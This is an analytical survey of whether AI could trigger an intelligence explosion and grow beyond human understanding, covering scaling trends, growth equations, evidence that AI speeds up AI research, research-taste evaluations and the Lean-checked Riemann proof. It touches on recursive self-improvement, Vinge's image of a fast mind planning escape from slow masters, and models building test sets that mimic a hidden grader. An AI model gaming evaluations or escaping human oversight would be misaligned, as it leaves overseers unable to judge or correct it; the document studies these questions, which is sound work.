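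One bit of information about whether a proof works may be more useful than thousands of bits about where people put commas, and the index rose faster when laboratories moved to reinforcement learning. But early gains can be misleading. When reinforcement learning used a tiny share of a laboratory's compute, the laboratory could increase it a hundredfold without making the whole training run much larger. Once it uses about as much compute as pretraining, another hundredfold increase makes the whole run about 50 times as large. Ord also wrote that developers had made little progress in scaling up pretraining since GPT-4, which was a reasonable reading until OpenAI's losses began to fall again in 2026.

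Reinforcement learning also teaches models to use more compute when they answer. A reasoning model can write out many pages of work, try several approaches and check the result before it replies. Companies usually plot the benefit against compute on a logarithmic axis, where a straight line means that each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord points out that brute force can produce a similar line. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt and can recognise a correct solution. With ten attempts it succeeds 10% of the time, with a hundred 63%, and with a thousand almost always. Plotted with attempts on a logarithmic axis, these success rates form an S-curve whose middle looks straight. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but finds little evidence of this in the chart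 OpenAI published.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. With 172 times as much compute per puzzle, it scored 87.5%, roughly halving its errors. Fogelson and colleagues report a similar pattern elsewhere, with steady gains over a wide range of compute and then diminishing returns. On METR's tasks, returns to extra thinking have so far diminished sharply, although task length has no upper limit in theory.

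A developer pays for pretraining once, but thinking time adds to the cost of every question. An ability that needs a lot of thinking time may therefore exist for a while before many people can afford it. The wait has been short lately. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen fivefold to thirteenfold a year since 2023. At tenfold a year, falling prices would cancel a 172-fold increase in cost in a little over two years.

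### If compute grew more slowly

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) modeled how slower growth in compute would affect task length. In their model, task length depends on training compute and algorithms, and researchers need compute for experiments to find better algorithms. Slower compute growth therefore slows progress in two ways, and they derive that the growth rate of task length must be proportional to that of compute. If compute grew by a factor of √5 (about 2.2) each year instead of a factor of 5, task length would double every eight months instead of every four.

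They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its own compute, in which growth slows. The model predicted that AI would finish month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than if the past trend continued.

This is the most direct estimate of how much the recent trend owes to compute, but the evidence is thin. Compute and task length both grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, so the data include no period of slow growth on which to test the model, and Fogelson and colleagues note that some of the task lengths are estimates from other test scores. The model also excludes the possibility that AI speeds up the search for algorithms enough to make up for scarcer compute. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration. If those gains came mostly from good ideas and needed few experiments, slower growth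 in compute would slow progress less than Whitfill and colleagues expect.

### How forecasts have turned out

People who forecast AI progress have mostly underestimated it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. The public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in other fields) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July.

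Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted a best score of only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of difficult, original mathematics problems. Models reached 94% by September.

Some of this error arises because test scores follow an S-curve. Where the curve is steep, a model only somewhat better than expected can score far higher than expected. Forecasters who looked at several years of data would also have averaged in the slower progress before 2024. But forecasts of revenue, which doesn't follow such a curve, were also too low.

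Forecasts of what AI can do unsupervised in real work may, by contrast, have been too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the task lengths AI can handle with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times too high compared with either company's figure.

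If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about a year and a half, which does little to weaken the claim that AI will get there eventually. Naam's more important finding is that between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. But four months is too short to tell whether it will, and real projects differ from test tasks in ways that could change within a few months.

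Todd's and Naam's findings are compatible. Models have improved faster than almost anyone expected on questions with definite answers, but they have done less well on messy work than those improvements seemed to imply.

### Levels far above human ability

At 14 points a year, the best score on the capability index would pass 300 in about nine years. Nobody can say what a model with that score could do, because the index is based on test results, and no existing test is hard enough to distinguish a 250-point model from a 300-point one. The formula can't rank models that all get full marks. Epoch AI can add harder tests, but someone has to write them and know the right answers.

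Task length has a different problem, because it depends on how long a person would take. A working lifetime is about 2,000 working weeks, or 11 doublings from the present level. At the current pace, AI would reach tasks of that length in a little over three years. METR can't time a person on such a task, so it would have to estimate the length, and a task that no person could ever finish has no length to estimate. Success on a 40-year task would also not be enough to put AI beyond human understanding, since the measure only covers work a person could do.

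Scaling laws don't depend on human performance in this way, but they are curves fitted to past models, and even a perfectly accurate one would predict only the loss. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling laws have predicted gains well over limited ranges but that simple ones sometimes break down. They conclude that exponential growth in effective compute could bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between.

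Mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check a proof that no mathematician was able to find. In 2026, models solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. That is direct evidence of ability above the best human level, with no extrapolation needed. For research taste or philosophical argument, the only test so far is whether human judges approve. METR's judges could see that the models' designs were poor. Once a model's designs are better than the judges' own, the judges may be unable to tell a slightly better design from a vastly better one, or from one that only looks good.

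## Whether AI that does AI research offsets diminishing returns

AI systems that can do AI research could keep improving AI after the supply of chips stops growing, by finding better algorithms to run on existing chips. Each improvement would also make these systems better at research, which could offset diminishing returns. If every advance takes twice as much research as the one before, progress need not slow as long as every advance also lets AI do twice as much research.

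### Good's argument and the proportionality thesis

In 1965, I. J. Good considered a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design one better still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

In Chalmers's argument, people build an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves, that AI builds a slightly better one, and so on. For the sequence to continue, any increase in intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as people, so the thesis only has to hold until then for AI to reach that level.

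Chalmers also describes how AI's improvement of itself could stall. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above the human level, however many generations followed.

Chalmers argues that gains won't shrink, because the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that Turing's work is a single example from very early in the field, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Other fields started well too. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because it comes from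 the problem itself, regardless of who works on it.

Thorstad also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design a computer. Turing's machines couldn't design anything, so they were not the first step in a chain of designers.

Both objections show that Chalmers's example is weak support for the thesis, not that the thesis is false. The second objection, that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, matters less now because Chalmers allows the argument to use another ability, such as programming, in place of intelligence, and today's AI systems can program and design experiments. The first objection is harder to answer because it depends on how quickly AI research becomes more difficult as AI improves.

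### A growth equation

Economists describe this contest between better researchers and harder problems with an equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines in detail:

dA/dt = kA^r

A measures how good AI is, and dA/dt is how fast it is improving. The constant k sets the overall speed, and the exponent r determines how the speed changes as A grows. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so A grows exponentially. If r is less than 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed.

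In a 2026 paper that Ord discusses, Tom Davidson and colleagues consider AI that can do research as well as a person, and take A to be the efficiency of its software. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. Ord combines this with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which gives

r = 1 + λ − β

Here λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number makes research 2^λ times as fast. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes research only 1.41 times as fast.

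β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the same amount of research brings a percentage improvement 2^β times smaller. The 1 in the formula is there because, without either effect, a fixed amount of research would improve A by a fixed percentage each year.

So r is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β, which means the growing number of AI researchers more than makes up for the growing difficulty. The table starts with A = 1 and sets k at 1 a year.

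| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year the three cases are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference, but after four years the fastest is more than 160 times ahead of the slowest.

Nobody expects anything to become infinite. A 1960 model of world population used a curve like the one in the last column, which reached infinity in 2026. Thorstad uses this as a warning, since population growth slowed long before 2026 and forecasters now expect a peak of around 11 billion. Ord agrees that such curves must stop fitting at some point, but they could still describe much of the rise.

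The slowest column matters more for the argument from hardware growth. With r at 0.8, returns diminish, but A still passes 1,000 in about 15 years without any extra chips. Even at r = 0.5, A grows with the square of time. Diminishing returns of this kind would rule out an explosion but not unlimited growth. However, Ord points out that the equation has no ceiling because economists chose a formula without one. It therefore can't be evidence that real AI has no ceiling.

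The equation also describes only the number of researchers, not their quality. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But even with unlimited efficiency, an AI might still be worse than people at some things. Much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers, and Ord thinks performance could level off on problems without them.

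### How long each research cycle takes

Good's machines improve one generation at a time, whereas in the equation every improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord thinks this difference determines whether growth could ever head towards infinity.

Suppose an AI's ability A rises by A² in every research cycle. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. That is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any finite number of cycles. The continuous version of the same rule, in which improvements take effect immediately, reaches infinity in the time of a single cycle.

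Growth in steps can only become infinite if the cycles themselves get shorter and shorter. Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, they then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The times add up to four years:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

If no cycle can take less than three months, because engineers still have to make and install the chips, the first four doublings take three years and nine months. After that, speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth. Ten years after the start, computers are about 500 million times as fast as they were.

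Ord expects something similar for AI. A new way of making chips can take decades to develop, and a better method of pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but Ord thinks it would soon run out of useful improvements to make this way unless the underlying model also changed. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, become a fast exponential once the improvement cycles could get no shorter, and then level off.

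Continuous growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, A grows at the rate A log A. Starting from 2.7, with time in years, A passes 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 500 million after three. The continuous equations produce this kind of growth only in a narrow range of cases, but Ord considers it the normal form of explosive growth when cycles take time.

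An increasing growth rate is therefore not enough to show that a singularity is coming. If a laboratory's AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, Ord would want to know how long each research cycle took. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report that time.

### Bottlenecks in AI research

Slow steps limit AI research just as they limit drug development. If AI makes nine-tenths of a project instant, the project goes only ten times as fast. Thorstad thinks it implausible that AI could remove every bottleneck, since some improvements depend on power stations, mines and factories.

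In a post on LessWrong, Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar argument about programming at Anthropic. Suppose staff used to spend half their time writing code and half on everything else, and each is useless without the other. Even if AI writes the code instantly, they can get at most twice as much done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Staff might, for example, switch to projects that need a lot of code and little else.

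Ord observes that if AI made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade's worth of advances. Bottlenecks that limit the speedup are therefore a better objection to an intelligence explosion than to the claim that AI will far surpass people.

The most disputed bottleneck is compute for experiments. AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips must share those chips with their experiments. The Forethought calculation in which unlimited researchers sped up progress only about thirtyfold depended on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

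Data from four companies give opposite answers on whether AI laboratories can replace compute with researchers, depending on how compute is measured. If research compute is counted directly, laboratories seem able to make the replacement fairly easily. If the measure is how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of the largest models, compute and researchers seem to be complements, so more of one is little use without more of the other. The largest models have grown so quickly that a laboratory with far more chips may not be able to run many more full-size experiments. Which answer applies depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models, and the data can't settle that.

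### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The closest outside look at a leading developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's records of model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

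The estimate is uncertain. The pace has risen by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the test results, and the factor falls to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

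Mowshowitz also notes that the speed-up is clear only when one counts Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone who looked only at the public ones could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The speed-up surprised even some specialists, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

Progress has also accelerated before without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI links the faster rise of its capability index from April 2024 to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. A new training method can therefore look like recursive self-improvement in test scores. Even METR's team, which had evidence besides test scores, thought other causes had mattered more than AI's help with research in late 2025.

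Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". AI progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed it. She adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound is disputed. A laboratory that works twice as fast because of AI will work four times as fast only if the resulting improvements make AI better at research faster than the research gets harder.

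The growth equation assumes that AI does all of the research, which isn't yet true. In a separate evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found the model substantially better than an earlier one at tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Choosing experiments

Compute for experiments is scarce, and an AI that chooses its experiments well needs less of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight tasks, such as choosing training data or training a small language model. The AI under test described each experiment in words. A second AI, the same one every time, wrote the code, ran it on one H100 chip and reported the result. The first AI then decided what to try next, until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed.

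Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same tasks with the same helper. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the best expert 40, its compute multiplier is two.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It could do in about 17 hours of chip time what the experts did in 40, and an average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

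This is direct evidence that better thinking can partly replace chips. But the quality of the final results, measured against the experts' results, has not accelerated. It has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Both findings can hold if returns diminish within each task. Suppose an expert's second 20 hours raise the score by only 5%. A model that is 5% ahead of the expert after 20 hours then has a multiplier of two, because the expert would need 40 hours to match it. The multiplier can therefore grow rapidly while the quality of the results grows much more slowly.

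Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions. They found none with a component that wasn't already in the research literature, and most combined or adjusted known methods. They warn that progress may slow if it comes to depend on inventions. But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. The tasks may have been too small to need a new idea.

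The models had some weaknesses that the experts didn't. The best human researchers first measured how much a result varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

### Choosing questions and judging the answers

TasteVal gave every model a problem to solve, but a researcher also has to decide which problems are worth solving. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political economy, the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones but mostly fail to pick better questions. Anthropic built a test of research judgement that uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and scores a model by how often it prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that even human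 researchers would agree with the test's answers only about 77% of the time.

A model with better judgement than the researchers would sometimes be right to disagree with them, so it too would score below 100%. This makes it hard to use human opinions to train or test an AI that is meant to surpass human judgement. If the judges reward an idea that only looks good, the next generation of AI will learn to repeat their mistake.

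Computers can judge some research ideas by their results. For example, they can check whether a new training method reaches the same loss with half the compute, even if nobody understands why it works. A feedback loop that only made AI more efficient could therefore continue without human judges. It is harder to check whether an AI has become better at judging which problems matter, or whether a method that works in small tests will also work on a large model.

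Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest how much the lack of a clear score could matter. When the models weren't told how their work would be scored on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores. The models built their own tests in nearly every attempt, and Opus 5.0 often built them from public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test would contain.

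Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that a weaker form of recursive improvement is already happening, in which AI produces or selects training data for its successors. They expect obstacles to slow recursive improvement eventually, but say nobody knows when.

### Estimates of r

None of the three values of r in the table is a measurement. Ord doesn't estimate r, and the value implied by Bostrom's best-known model has little support. Bostrom assumes that an AI twice as intelligent can apply twice as much effort to a problem that has become half as hard, which gives r = 2. He bases the assumption that the problem becomes half as hard on Moore's law, supposing that computers kept improving while research effort stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that research effort rose 18-fold.

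Yet those same figures don't support a low r for chips. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 15% more research than the last, which makes β about a fifth of λ. If doubling the performance of chips also doubled the number of AI researchers, effort would grow much faster than difficulty. With λ at 1, r would be 1.8, and with λ at 0.5 it would be 1.4. But the chip industry also needed increasingly expensive factories, which extra researchers can't replace, and a new generation of chips takes years to produce.

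For AI software, the answer depends on what counts as research effort. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year and λ is 1. If effort means people, and their number doubles each year, β is about 0.63 and r is about 1.4. If effort means compute, and it grows fivefold a year, β is about 1.46 and r is about 0.5. Both values of r are too high if part of the measured efficiency gain came from using larger models, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Whether the estimate of r is above or below 1 therefore depends on whether laboratories can replace compute with researchers, which is disputed.

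*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, estimates returns to research in several kinds of software. The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and their margins of error are so wide that the data are compatible with both 0.8 and 1.2. The data also come from research done by humans.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model Kokotajlo helped develop. The probability that better choice of experiments alone would set off a singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes what they measured on single chips also holds at the largest laboratories.

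Even a precise measurement of r would describe only the range it covered. Ord shows that growth can slow for a while and still explode later, or accelerate for a while and then stop. If Anthropic's pace doubled a second time faster than it did the first, that would be some evidence for an r above 1, provided that its staff and chip supply had not also grown faster.

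## Whether very capable AI would be beyond human understanding

AI could improve very quickly and still be understandable to humans. It would exceed human understanding only if ability can go far beyond the human level and if minds that capable are hard for people to follow.

### Room above human ability

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence with a definite upper end. They imagine testing an agent in every environment that a computer program could describe. In each environment the agent acts, receives rewards and tries to collect as many as it can. Its score is the sum, over all environments, of

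2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. Simpler environments count more, but an agent has to do well in many different kinds to get a high score.

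AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score. At each step it considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because that would require knowing which of those programs ever finish, and no program can work that out in every case. Real machines can only approximate it. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, calls this end of the scale "theoretically well understood".

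People are presumably well below AIXI, but nobody can calculate how far, because no program can compute K in every case. The score can't exceed 1, so a huge difference in ability that showed up only in complicated environments would make only a small difference to the score. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure K. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a badly chosen language, even AIXI can behave foolishly.

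Clearer evidence shows that abilities beyond the human level are possible. The best chess programs are already hundreds of Elo points above any human player. Human brains are also limited by the size of the birth canal and a power supply of about 20 watts, limits that don't apply to computers.

The AI researcher Alexander Lerchner suggested in 2026 that systems trained on human concepts, as present ones are, may be unable to get past them. Genewein and colleagues discuss this as a possible "abstraction barrier". Such a barrier would make AI easier to understand, since all its ideas would be built from ones people already had. A model trained only on medieval medical texts, for example, might combine the four humours in ways no physician had thought of and still never arrive at the idea of a germ. The barrier would matter less for a system that could do experiments, or that learned without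 human examples, as AlphaZero did in chess.

### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge distinguishes two ways a machine could exceed people. A "weakly superhuman" mind works like a human mind, only faster. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could spend ten years planning an escape while about five minutes passed for the masters.

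A "strongly superhuman" mind would be a different kind of mind from a human one, and Vinge finds it hard to say what it would be like. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it wouldn't, speed alone can't give one kind of mind every insight of another, and a strongly superhuman mind might have insights that people could never reach.

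A weakly superhuman mind would be hard to understand because it would produce far too many arguments for a person to read. A person could still follow any one of them, because a person could have thought of it. People might be unable to follow even one argument from a strongly superhuman mind.

Kurzweil replied in 2001 that people can say meaningful things about minds far beyond their own because they can think abstractly. He compared this to black holes, which physicists have learned a good deal about although nobody has been inside one. The comparison supports less than Kurzweil wants. Physicists know how a black hole's mass affects the stars around it but very little about what happens at its centre. Similarly, people might know that a superintelligence can't send a signal faster than light but have no idea what it is thinking.

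*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers a society of simulated minds that all speed up together. Its members would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. Outsiders would see activity that became too fast to follow and eventually looked like noise, because well-compressed information has no visible pattern, much like a zip file opened in a text editor. But that applies to what the minds tell one another. Outsiders would still see what the minds did to the world, and an AI that wanted people to understand a message could send it uncompressed.

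Another of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence is for people to link themselves closely to computers. This would raise the level of human intelligence, so people might then understand an AI that nobody can follow unaided. However, Vinge worries that the first people with such help would form "a rather sinister elite".

### Deutsch's universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that nothing could be beyond people's understanding in the way that human ideas are beyond a dog's. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human minds are universal in a similar way, because people can explain anything that has an explanation. Dogs can't, so their failure to understand human ideas doesn't show that people have a similar limit. An AI might have more speed and memory, but people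 can add to their own with technology. Deutsch argues that claiming some things would still be beyond human understanding is like appealing to the supernatural.

The argument depends on moving from what people can compute to what they can understand. Given enough time, a person with pencil and paper could carry out every operation of a language model. If the model used a trillion adjustable numbers to produce each token, one token would take about two trillion operations, or 63,000 years at one operation a second. But even someone who could finish in an afternoon might have no idea why the model produced that token. Universality in computing shows that people can carry out the steps, but universality in explanation is a separate claim, supported mainly by the success of science so far.

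An AI's plan could also be beyond human understanding because it would take too long to learn. If the shortest adequate explanation took 200 years to learn, nobody would live long enough to understand it, even though the plan could be explained. Deutsch can reply that people may one day live longer or think faster. Vinge doubts that a longer life would be enough, because a mind that stayed at the same capacity would look like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. The mind would have to grow in capacity, and might end up with little in common with the person it started as.

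People already overcome the limits of one lifetime by dividing the work. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians decide that a proof is correct, gives the example of the classification of the finite simple groups. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in hundreds of articles, and no referee read all of it. They announced it complete in 1983, but one part had a gap until 2004, when two of them filled it with more than 1,200 pages. A community can therefore know things that no member fully understands, though it may also overlook a gap for two decades.

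Some facts may have no short explanation. Computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces, and in one of these the stronger side can force checkmate but needs 549 moves. Even grandmasters can't say what long stretches of these moves are for, and there may be no explanation shorter than a list of the variations. Deutsch could call such a fact inexplicable and therefore outside his claim, but his claim would then allow an AI to use any number of facts that people can't understand.

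Unlike Deutsch, Yampolskiy concludes that people could not fully comprehend an accurate explanation of a superintelligence's decisions, partly because human memory is so limited. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Deutsch is talking about what people could understand with unlimited time and better tools, while Yampolskiy is talking about people as they are. Yampolskiy's view matters more to someone who has to decide this week whether to follow an AI's advice.

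### Predicting the result without the moves

Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that no person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them all could also make them, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. This contradicts the assumption that it is more intelligent than any person.

The proof rules out predicting every decision, but not predicting many of them. A beginner can tell that a grandmaster whose queen is under attack will probably do something about it. People can also predict results without predicting decisions, as with Deep Blue. Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, that a spectator who can't foresee Kasparov's moves may still be confident that he will beat a weaker opponent. The Elo formula quantifies that confidence. The best program of 2021 should take about 98% of the points against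 a player with the highest rating any human has reached.

In chess, the rules set the goal, and thousands of past games establish a player's rating. A new AI system may have neither a known goal nor a rating. If nobody knows its goal, Yudkowsky's reasoning implies only that the system will probably achieve it, whatever it is.

Even when the goal is clear, experts can misjudge whether an AI will reach it. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao thought the Riemann hypothesis was out of reach for current AI, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Five weeks later, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved it.

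### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people can learn ideas that a machine found on its own. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that distinguished the moves it chose from inferior ones, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept the concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples.

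Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new positions of the same kinds, and all four found its moves more often than before. They learned the concepts from examples, without anyone having to put them into words.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Schut and colleagues had also excluded concepts that the weaker network couldn't learn. Their result is good evidence that people can learn some superhuman ideas, but it can't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn.

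### Absorbing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI systems contributed two major results on the Riemann hypothesis in the autumn of 2026, and mathematicians found one much easier to understand than the other. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, all lie on one line. If it is true, the number of primes below any given number stays close to a simple estimate.

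The easier one was OpenAI's proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version that allows zeros off the line but not all the way to the edge of the region where they could be. OpenAI announced it on 6 October among 377 results. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had worked through the proof within two weeks, and one called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

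Others soon built on OpenAI's argument. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) changes its parameters to confine the zeros more tightly. For *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), a mathematician supplied an idea, an OpenAI model wrote the first proof, and the mathematician then improved it. People who can change a proof and get a better result have understood at least part of it, even if an AI helped them.

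Alpöge released the proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November as 17,374,215 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. He published only a four-page note with it, and Fukui reports that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. The outline in the note made no sense to experts. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Claude had also produced a written version, which is 60,000 pages long according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

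Checking the proof took about a day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists the four questions that mattered, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier. One was whether the hypothesis as written in Lean means the same as the usual version. The others were whether the code compiles, whether it really proves the hypothesis, and whether it takes advantage of a bug in the kernel. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel and the parts the theorems depend on through a second, independently written kernel. He reports no errors in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). On 21 November, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof.

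None of this required anyone to understand the argument. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". On the same day as Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand in the traditional way. Mathematicians could read this proof, but Torres reports that within hours readers using AI models had found problems in it. For a few days, the only proof mathematicians could trust was therefore Alpöge's, which they could not read.

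The length of the Riemann proof's Lean code is a poor measure of how hard the proof is to understand. Reading all of it would take about 12 years at 500 lines an hour, eight hours a day, without a day off. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in September 2026, has more than 13 million lines, but mathematicians have had a readable proof of that theorem since 1995. The Riemann proof also shrank quickly. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted and one person could read in 19 working days.

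Understanding has come more slowly, but it has come in stages. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three steps:

1. A long construction shows that a certain sum over prime numbers stays below a limit throughout some very large ranges.
2. A zero to the right of the line would conflict with that limit, so there are none.
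3. The zeros are arranged symmetrically, so there are none to the left either.

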